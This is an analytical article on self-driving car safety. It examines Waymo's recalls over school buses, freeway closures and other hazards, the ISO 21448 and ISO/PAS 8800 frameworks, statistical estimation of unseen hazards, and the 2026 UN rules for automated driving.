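Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no driver can catch the system's mistakes. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles already on the road has to report it to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, and recall them. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, and it often finishes the update before it files the report. The first six rows below come from its filings and the last two from press reports:

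| Filed | Trigger | Reported incidents | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup towed backwards at an angle | Two cars hit the same pickup | 444 | Software |
| June 2024 | A utility pole standing within the road | One collision | 672 | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains across the road | 16 collisions | 1,212 | Software |
| December 2025 | A stopped school bus that the car seemed to be blocking | 12 citations, no collisions | 3,067 | Software |
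| May 2026 | A flooded lane on a faster road | One empty car slowed but drove on | 3,791 | Restrictions, with a final remedy to follow |
| July 2026 | Construction zones on freeways | At least 13 cars drove in | 3,871 | Software and operational changes |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, no collisions | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | One collision | 4,488 | Software |

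The six filings do not use the vocabulary of ISO 21448, and Waymo gave no answer in the form's field for the cause of the defect in any of them. Readers usually learn what triggered the behaviour but have to infer the underlying insufficiency.

### A pickup, a pole and a row of gates

The towed pickup is the best example of a scenario that nobody had considered. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards in December 2023. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's software mispredicted its movement, and a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In ISO's terms, the scenario was in Area 3 until the first collision, and Waymo had no time to act on it before the second.

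Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for the car to hit the utility pole: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it; the perception software gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do; it was in the car's intended path; and nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided. All four held in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, when an empty car hit the pole while pulling over at low speed. Waymo changed both the software and the map, although correcting either might have prevented this collision.

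Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified collisions with gates and chains as an area for improvement, and was working on updates, when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024. The scenario was therefore in Area 2. The cars kept driving while the engineers worked on it, which ISO 21448 allows if the remaining risk is low enough. NHTSA knew of seven collisions when its investigation began, and Waymo later reported nine more. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone, but Waymo did not publish a calculation of the remaining risk.

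### Two rules that conflicted at school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's engineers knew this kind of rule and had built it into the software. Their cars slowed down or stopped for school buses, but some then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. The software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. The rule had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

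Each rule makes sense by itself, but the specification apparently lacked a reliable order of priority between them, which is an insufficiency of specification. The new predictions activated it. They may themselves have been a performance insufficiency, since a school bus that is loading children does not need anyone to clear the way. The remedy stopped the software from putting the second rule above the first. At Tempe, by contrast, Uber's engineers had left out a rule for jaywalkers.

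### Which area did the stopped bus belong to?

A stopped school bus was always a known scenario under the broader reading of "known", because any catalogue of American traffic would include one. But people also have to know what their car will do in that scenario, and that knowledge changed during the autumn of 2025.

Before the August release, the stopped-bus scenario seems to have been in Area 1 for this behaviour, since Waymo reports that the conflict appeared only with the new software. When Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, the scenario was in Area 3, because it was hazardous but the company believed it was safe. It moved to Area 2 in October, when the engineers identified the cause.

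An update can thus make a familiar scenario unknown again even if nothing on the road changes. Regression tests usually protect against this, but a simple test with a parked bus might have missed the problem, because the car moved off only when it predicted that it was in the way. To trigger that prediction, the test would have needed the right position or movement of the bus or another priority vehicle nearby. An engineer who had not thought of the conflict between the rules would have had little reason to vary those details.

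### Incidents after the fix

Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not yet have had the update, but the one involved in December should have had it.

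The next documented case had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who can advise the cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

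Waymo's fix for the conflict between the rules could not have prevented that mistake. The scenario was the same as in the autumn, but a different weakness made it hazardous. An analysis under Clause 7 should have covered wrong answers from the assistant, one of which was enough here to send the car past the bus.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, had already concluded that the recall failed to fully address the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

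The incidents therefore continued, but they may have become rarer. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to fewer than two. If the fleet also grew, the rate per kilometre would have fallen further.

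*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it had received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because an incident leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts on it, and schools close for the summer. The first known incident in September 2025 did not lead to a citation.

### Monitoring in operation

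Clause 13 of ISO 21448, on the operation phase, covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve the problems found there. Waymo's account of autumn 2025 closely matches this process. Its field monitoring detected the first incident on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. A rising rate of such incidents, rather than an injury, led engineers to investigate in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car had it eight weeks after the first incident.

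Media reports prompted NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025), which began on 17 October. The school bus in the January case had cameras on its stop arms to record passing vehicles. Sources like these, independent of the company, are valuable because a manufacturer's own monitoring relies partly on what its cars perceive. If a car wrongly treats a bus's signals as inactive, its records may contain nothing that looks like a violation.

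Monitoring also does not determine what to do while engineers are still looking for the cause. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin and asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times the letter requested. Such a pause would have been a functional restriction under Clause 8, and it would have protected the children at those times even if engineers had not yet found every reason the cars drove on.

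### Floods and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo restricted its service after one of its cars encountered a flood. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and carried on. Either there was no requirement to stop, or the software didn't meet it. The same day, Waymo used weather information and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. This interim measure depends on predicting where floods will occur.

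Freeway construction zones have been much harder to deal with. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason resembles the school bus problem, in which a sensible rule also overrode a more important one.

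Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed the software and resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide on 17 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) adds that the company had been using them in five of its 13 service areas. Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of November.

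The other November recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

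The industry already knew about the hazard of construction zones before 2026. In 2024, Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, had included among their examples a robotaxi that drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. For school buses and freeway closures, at least, moving a scenario out of Area 3 was easier than getting it to stay in Area 1, which took repeated attempts.

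### Is it a safety problem if nobody gets hurt?

No Waymo car is known to have hit anyone while passing a stopped school bus. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen argue that existing standards are poorly suited to such cases. ISO 21448 uses ISO 26262's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of injury to people. Koopman and Widen add that ISO 21448 generally assumes losses will come mainly from crashes.

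A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 school buses a year, and one pass in 100,000 injures a child. The expected harm is one injury every 1,000 years. If the same fleet prevents dozens of injuries a year by crashing less than human drivers do, its maker could call the extra risk negligible. It could also point out that people often break this rule. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

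Koopman and Widen think some behaviour should be unacceptable even when the overall risk is acceptable. They imagine cars that reduce rear-end collisions by rolling through stop signs when the junction looks clear, and a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. They also cite dozens of reports of robotaxis obstructing San Francisco's emergency services, often by stopping, which a car may do to avoid a crash. They would redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would limit overall risk, and others could protect particular groups or require the car to obey a traffic law.

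ISO 21448 allows qualitative acceptance criteria, so a maker can require that its cars never pass a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the estimated risk. The standard's definition of unreasonable risk also refers to what is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A society that forbids drivers to pass these buses has arguably judged the risk of passing them unacceptable. Under the standard, makers evaluate hazardous behaviour before it harms anyone, so the absence of a collision does not justify ignoring it.

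Koopman and Widen anticipate this kind of answer. They argue that firms interested mainly in compliance will choose the cheapest reading, and that a standard should state its intended meaning explicitly. They seem right about what the standard obliges a maker to do. It permits a rule about school buses but doesn't require one, so a maker can calculate the expected injuries instead. The answer is also weaker for the blocked fire engines. A patient's death caused by the delay could count as harm, but property damage alone, or a burden that falls repeatedly on one poor neighbourhood, does not fit the definition.

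American regulation has been closer to the alternative that Koopman and Widen propose. They observe that NHTSA looks for patterns of problem behaviour and has not historically asked whether a vehicle is safer overall. California's freeway ban followed that approach, and so did the school bus recall, since there had been no collision.

### Ten common hazards or 100,000 rare ones

Fixing hazards as they appear makes a car safe only if fewer new ones eventually appear. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that this always happens. If the risk is heavy-tailed, meaning that it comes from an enormous number of triggering conditions that are each extremely rare, finding enough of them could be too expensive.

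Imagine two cars that behave hazardously equally often. For one of them, ten types of situation account for all the risk. For the other, 100,000 types do. Each car drives 10 million km, and its engineers then fix every type they have seen, perfectly and without side effects:

| | Ten common types | 100,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each type | 1 per million km | 1 per 10 billion km |
| Total rate before the fixes | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km |
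| Expected events in 10 million km | 100 | 100 |
| Expected events of each type | 10 | 0.001 |
| Share of the risk left after the fixes | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Types seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 100 |

The chance of missing a type is e^(−λd), where λ is its rate and d is the distance. For a common type, this is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so almost none of the first car's risk remains. For a rare type, it is e^(−0.001), or 99.9%, so the second team has reduced its risk by only about 0.1%, even though it has fixed about 100 types, ten times as many as the first.

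The second car would have to drive almost 7 billion km to halve its risk. Even over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, the same process would have removed only about 4% of the risk. Engineers could still use a zero-event road test to find out that the total rate was too high, but the test would not help them reduce it.

Real roads presumably have both common and rare hazards, which could make early progress misleading. If each kind caused half of the risk in the example, the first 10 million km would cut the total risk by half, but the next 10 million km would barely reduce it further. An engineer who extended the early trend would wrongly expect the car to become safe soon.

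The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because one fix often covers many types. Waymo changed its software to avoid poles and similar permanent objects, not just the one pole in Phoenix. If each of the second team's 100 fixes also removed 99 related types, the risk would fall by about 10% instead of 0.1%. A broad precaution, such as slowing down whenever the scene is hard to interpret, could reduce the risk further. Koopman and Widen also accept that technical approaches may keep a car acceptably safe despite a heavy tail.

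But the example assumes perfect fixes, which is too optimistic. The June update did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, and the August 2025 release created a hazard at school buses while changing something else. The recalls alone cannot show how heavy the tail is. Regulators look for patterns, so repeated problems are more likely to lead to recalls than isolated ones. Waymo's fleet also grew about tenfold between the first recall and the latest, which would reveal more rare situations even if the software had stayed the same.

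Koopman and Wagner conclude that developers will have to release cars before they can be highly confident of their safety. Under their approach, a "positive trust balance", the evidence at release must support a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough. The developer must then use near misses and other early signs from the field to reduce the uncertainty, without waiting for crashes. Waymo's first school bus incident was one such sign. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448, despite its provisions for improvement in service, is still based on the presumption that the risk is already reasonable on the day of release. The weakness of the trust approach is that other road users bear the uncertainty in the meantime without being asked.

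### Estimating the hazards nobody has seen

Engineers can get some idea of which kind of car they have by counting the types of event that they have seen exactly once. The method is called Good–Turing estimation. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and biologists have used similar methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If there have been n events, and f₁ of them belong to types seen only once, then

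f₁ / n

estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type never seen before.

A hazard type with rate λ has probability e^(−λd) of remaining unseen over distance d, so on average it contributes λe^(−λd) to the rate of unseen hazards. Its probability of appearing exactly once is λd·e^(−λd), or d times that contribution. Across all types, the expected number seen exactly once is therefore d times the expected rate of unseen hazards. If f₁ types were seen once, f₁/d estimates that rate, and dividing it by the overall rate, n/d, gives f₁/n.

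The car with ten common types has about 100 events in 10 million km, and almost certainly none of its types appears only once, so the estimate is 0%. The true share is 0.005%. The car with 100,000 rare types also has about 100 events, but nearly all are of different types, so the estimate is close to 100%. The true share is 99.9%. The engineers can make both estimates without knowing how many types exist. The estimate is imprecise when counts are small. If 5 of the 100 events were of types seen once, that number could easily have been 2 or 8 by chance.

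The estimate assumes independent events and constant rates. Waymo's recalls break both assumptions. Two of its cars hit the same pickup within minutes, so a simple count would count this type of event twice, although only one pickup was involved. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. The traffic, the service area and the software all changed between recalls.

Fixing hazards immediately also distorts the count. If the engineers of the car with ten common types repaired each one perfectly after its first appearance, they would see ten events, each of a different type. The estimate would be 100% when almost no risk remained. To use the method, a company has to keep the software unchanged while it collects events, or replay one large set of recordings through a single version.

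Somebody also has to notice every event and decide which ones are of the same type. "Passes a stopped school bus" could be one type, or an engineer could separate the cases in which a car tried to clear the way from those in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Finer divisions produce more types that appear only once. If a type included the exact time and place, every event would be unique and the estimate would always be 100%. The divisions are most useful when one repair would remove a whole type. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a scraped gate counts as much as an injured child.

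### Rare conditions in training data

Machine learning researchers have applied the same idea to data instead of incidents. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) ask how much of a system's future operation will occur in conditions its data barely cover. They divide the conditions into states and define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. When τ is 1, this is the probability of meeting a state that never appeared, which f₁/n estimates.

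They then split a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in covered states + B × accuracy in blind-spot states

where B is the blind-spot mass. For instance, a detector that is right 99% of the time in covered states and 70% of the time in the rest would have an overall accuracy of about 96% if B were 10%. A larger network might not help much if most of the errors come from the conditions with too little data.

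Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable motion sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities such as walking. In one public data set, they started with 14 activities as the states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number of states to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass grew each time, although the recordings were the same. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability was in states seen fewer than five times. The figure was also about 95% for the records of 275 hospital admissions, divided by diagnosis code.

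Pal and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general, but it may have more to do with how finely they divided the data, since few diagnosis codes will appear five times in 275 admissions. The motion samples are also not independent, because they came from two people and each five-second stretch overlapped the next by half. For the reported results, the researchers also set each state's probability equal to its share of the data, which gives a state that never appeared a probability of zero. The 95% therefore covers states seen one to four times and excludes unrecorded states, which the Good–Turing estimate was meant to capture.

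For a driving system, engineers could define the states by weather, type of road and type of road user, and use the blind-spot mass to decide what to record next. It might have revealed that a pedestrian detector had too few examples of people in work clothes, but only if the definition of a state included clothing. The measure also wouldn't separate hazardous conditions from merely unfamiliar ones, because it counts a rare state in which the car drives well (Area 4) the same way as a rare hazardous state (Area 3).

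## How ISO/PAS 8800 extends the scheme to machine learning

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has some guidance on machine learning in an annex. In December 2024, ISO published much fuller guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Like the first version of ISO 21448, it is a publicly available specification and therefore provisional.

### What the document keeps, adds and leaves out

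ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the division between the two older standards, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctioning AI elements and extending ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It adds a causal model of AI errors, a method for deriving safety requirements for an AI system, a life cycle for datasets, and guidance on arguing that the system is safe.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to engineers who work on the whole vehicle. They decide, for example, how often the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, and they give the team that trains the pedestrian detector a requirement to meet.

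ISO concedes that it cannot specify in detail what would make the risk from AI acceptably low, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project team has to make its own argument that the risk is acceptably low.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as software that optimises an engine. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 covers the conventional code inside that system, such as the code that prepares sensor data.

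Skoglund and colleagues add a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. They stress that the model keeps some safety requirements of its own unless the monitor can catch all of the model's failures. Such a monitor is much harder to build for a pedestrian detector, because it would have to detect pedestrians itself to catch every one the model missed.

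### From a gap in the data to a failure on the road

The causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 consists of a chain of cause and effect, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Burton (2022) proposed in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that it include such a model.

In Burton's own chain, a cause such as unsuitable training data produces an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs then trigger an error in the model's output. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing doesn't compensate for it. A tracker, for example, can compensate by bridging a few missed frames.

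The chain in ISO 21448 starts with the insufficiency. Adding the cause is useful because engineers cannot open a neural network and correct the weakness by hand, but they can change the data or the design that produced it. Burton applies the model to pedestrian detection:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Does not generalise | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
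| Missed pedestrian | Not robust | Small input changes alter the result | Training on altered images | A certified limit on tolerable changes |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated scores | Recalibration | None |
| False positive | Does not generalise | Conditions differ from the training data | None | Check for unfamiliar inputs |

Burton leaves aside faults in the hardware and software that run the model. ISO/PAS 8800 includes them, so it covers both training data that lacks a certain kind of image and a memory error that corrupts the network. Either could make the car miss the same pedestrian.

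The last row of the table describes the kind of check that made SMIRK, the simulated braking system, ignore road workers. In Burton's chain, the check is a safeguard that acts after the model has made an error, but SMIRK's check was also a trained network, with a gap in its own training data. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so engineers would have to analyse the check as carefully as the detector.

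### Requirements for a model that nobody can fully specify

Since engineers cannot list the correct output for every image, Burton expresses safety as a contract:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

A stands for the assumptions about the input and G for what the system M must guarantee when they hold. No learned detector will keep such a promise for every image, so Burton relaxes it to a probability:

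P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as G. Engineers have to add what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how well hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

ISO/PAS 8800 similarly has engineers refine the definition of the input space, the range of inputs the AI system has to handle. The operational design domain might specify daylight and a top speed. For a camera-based detector, the refined definition could add pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at most half hidden, in images with no more than a stated amount of noise.

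The limits of the input space need to be chosen carefully, because narrowing them makes the requirement easier to meet without making the road safer. If the definition leaves out pedestrians who are more than half hidden, the detector can pass its tests and still miss a child stepping out between parked cars. Engineers at vehicle level then have to handle that case, perhaps by slowing the car beside parked cars.

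The probability also depends on how often each input occurs, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of images in dry weather and 10% in rain. If it rains during 5% of the driving, the true failure rate is about 0.6%. A test set with only 1% rain would put it at about 0.2%.

### A car that mistakes its road for a motorway

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, derives AI requirements for a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the paper's scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and the software wrongly determines that it is on the motorway. The software offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then follows a badly calculated path out of its lane and hits something.

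Their ISO 26262 analysis rates the possible injuries as severe but gives this hazard no integrity level, because the driver is responsible for the car and the situation is rare. If the situation were one class more common, the hazard would be rated level A. The hazard fails the coarser check in ISO 21448, which does not include rarity, so the engineers must assess the remaining risk.

They assume that this risk is too high and set a system requirement: the car must use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its operational design domain. From this they derive nine requirements for the AI module that makes the judgement, including these:

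| Starting point | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is up to 5 metres off |
| Reliability | Be right at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Differ by at most 2% in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |
| Hazard analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds |
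| Known weakness | If the position drifts more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less |

Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, and it shows how much can go wrong in this step. The module makes at least five judgements a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 wrong judgements in that time, but the other half of the same requirement allows only one. The two figures are compatible only if the second is the limit that applies, or if it counts something other than individual judgements, such as whole episodes.

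Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway could also cause the rear-end collision that ISO's emergency braking example is meant to prevent. The confidence limit would not help if the module wrongly reported with high confidence that the car was on the motorway. The skid marks in the NHTSA study posed the same problem.

### From the requirement to the recordings

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a traceable link between each AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements that support it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset life cycle. Engineers write requirements for the dataset, design it, collect and label the data, verify and validate the dataset, and keep updating it after the cars are on the road. They also analyse what could go wrong in the first three steps, for example by applying the guide word "no" to a planned set of images and noticing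 that it has no pedestrians at night.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists properties that a safe dataset should have. Completeness means that the data cover the whole input space. Independence means that information does not leak between the training and test data, as it does when neighbouring frames of one video end up in both. A model can then score well on the test by memorising the street. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public mapping datasets in which the same places appear in the training and test data. When researchers split the data by place, measured performance fell sharply.

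The motorway example stops at the AI requirements, but the next step might look like this. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and perform about equally well in three kinds of area, on wet and dry roads. That gives six combinations. The dangerous error happens on roads that look like motorways and run beside them, so the test data need such roads in every combination. If the module makes no mistake on 299 independent stretches of road, engineers can be 95% confident that it is at least 99% accurate there, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. The dataset requirement would then be:

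- at least 299 separate stretches of motorway-like road close to a motorway for each combination, or 1,794 in total
- no stretch that also appears in the training data
- a label for each stretch, checked against a survey and not against the map the car uses

A thousand frames from one stretch of road would count as one stretch. To verify the dataset, engineers count the stretches and check the labels. Validation is harder because they have to judge whether the listed roads are the right ones. The list would not include a temporary carriageway through roadworks unless somebody thought of it. But a reviewer can at least see what the team asked for, as with SMIRK's data requirements.

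Requirements that are easy to check may also test the wrong thing. One sample requirement in the 2025 paper allows pedestrians in the dataset to be at most 70% hidden. The proposed tests check values just above and below the limit, such as 70.1% and 69.9%. But a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also pass, and a detector trained on it might never learn to recognise someone partly hidden behind a parked car.

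### An argument in place of a pass mark

Under ISO/PAS 8800, an assurance argument should combine quantitative targets with qualitative reasoning. Burton's four categories of evidence show what such an argument could contain. For the motorway module, engineers would measure the failure rate directly and study how the errors are distributed, since errors concentrated beside one motorway are worse for the people who live there. They would also measure the share of errors that the confidence limit catches and explain their choice of model and data.

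Burton calls the remaining step from such evidence to the real failure rate a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. One piece of evidence can partly make up for gaps in another. For instance, if the failure rate was estimated using too few wet roads, a separate study of how rain affects the module makes the estimate more credible. But ISO does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same module.

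The argument also has to stay valid after release. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for re-evaluating it periodically and for reapproving a retrained system before it returns to the road. Waymo's August 2025 release, which created the school bus problem, shows why this is needed.

### Who divides up the acceptable risk?

Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible target for the whole car. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the car meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. The paper does not derive this one-in-1,000 figure. It proposes testing the car, comparing the result with the target and tightening the limits if necessary.

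*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a paper by engineers at BMW and elsewhere, identifies the main gap in the standards as the lack of a clear method for dividing a vehicle's risk target into error rates for its components. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this division has already been made, and ISO 21448 suggests it for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. ISO 26262 does not help either, because apart from random hardware failures it calls for engineers to remove every error they find, which nobody can do for a perception system.

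The problem hardly arises at Level 2, because a simple limit on steering force prevents swerves that the driver could not correct, and the driver handles the rest. The maker might accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate on the road. A Level 3 car has no driver supervising it, so safety depends much more on its perception.

The paper objects to keeping two sets of documents consistent, including their different terms, such as "situations" in ISO 26262 and "scenarios" in ISO 21448. It also calls the name "safety of the intended functionality" misleading when a sensor misses a pedestrian, because nobody intends that failure. ISO/PAS 8800 adds terms from ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard on AI, and needs a section to map the levels in all three vocabularies onto each other.

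BMW's alternative uses neutral terms and a single process. Engineers list hazardous scenarios and design a redundant system for them. They then measure how uncertain each component's performance is and simulate many random variations of each scenario to calculate the total risk. They use a sensitivity analysis to find the components that contribute most to that risk, improve those components, and repeat the calculation.

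In the paper's simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect them. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Adding one to each count, and two to the number of encounters, gives estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. (This is the Bayesian estimate if all rates were equally likely beforehand.) The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

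p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about one failure in 91,000 encounters. Testing the whole car as a black box would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many, to reach the same estimate.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which the paper assumes for this first analysis because they are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Suppose something hides the pedestrian from all three in one encounter in 10,000. The failure rate would then be ten times higher, and there would be less than a 10% chance that the 1,000 test encounters included such a case. The method lets engineers divide the risk, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well they know what the components have in common.

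BMW used the framework to develop and gain approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This is good evidence that a carmaker can do the calculation for a narrow domain, but a city has far more scenarios to list.

ISO says openly that the document leaves the risk target to vehicle engineers, which is reasonable for a document about AI components. Skoglund and colleagues describe a partial answer to the criticism. If the AI system cannot meet its allotted requirements, for example because suitable data are hard to find, its developers send the problem back to the vehicle engineers, who can restrict the operating conditions or add another kind of sensor. This corrects a bad division of the risk but gives no method for dividing it in the first place. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's work on missed frames comes closer to such a method because it derives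 a limit for the detector from a collision, but it covers only a few manoeuvres.

### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all three documents. The second edition of ISO 21448 entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, an early stage in which experts are still writing the text. The draft's stated scope still separates insufficiencies of specification from performance insufficiencies and does not mention AI. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

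At least part of the third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Comments on the second working draft of Part 9, which covers safety analyses, closed on 3 March 2026. The draft still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, as the first edition did in 2011. Working drafts can change a great deal, but so far these two keep the separation that BMW's engineers want to remove.

### The rules adopted in 2026

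Governments have meanwhile begun to make some of this work compulsory. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules do not cover driver assistance. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum expects them to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the older treaty, from 1958, will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other treaty, which has no such arrangement.

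Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". ISO also defines safety in terms of unreasonable risk. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version for the second treaty, lists a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary of the draft, regulators will also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

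That phrase does not match Area 3. It would include a jaywalker whom the engineers forgot, because they could have foreseen one, but it might not include a pickup towed backwards at an angle, which Waymo's engineers had not considered. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk is broader, since a risk can be unreasonable even if nobody thought of its cause.

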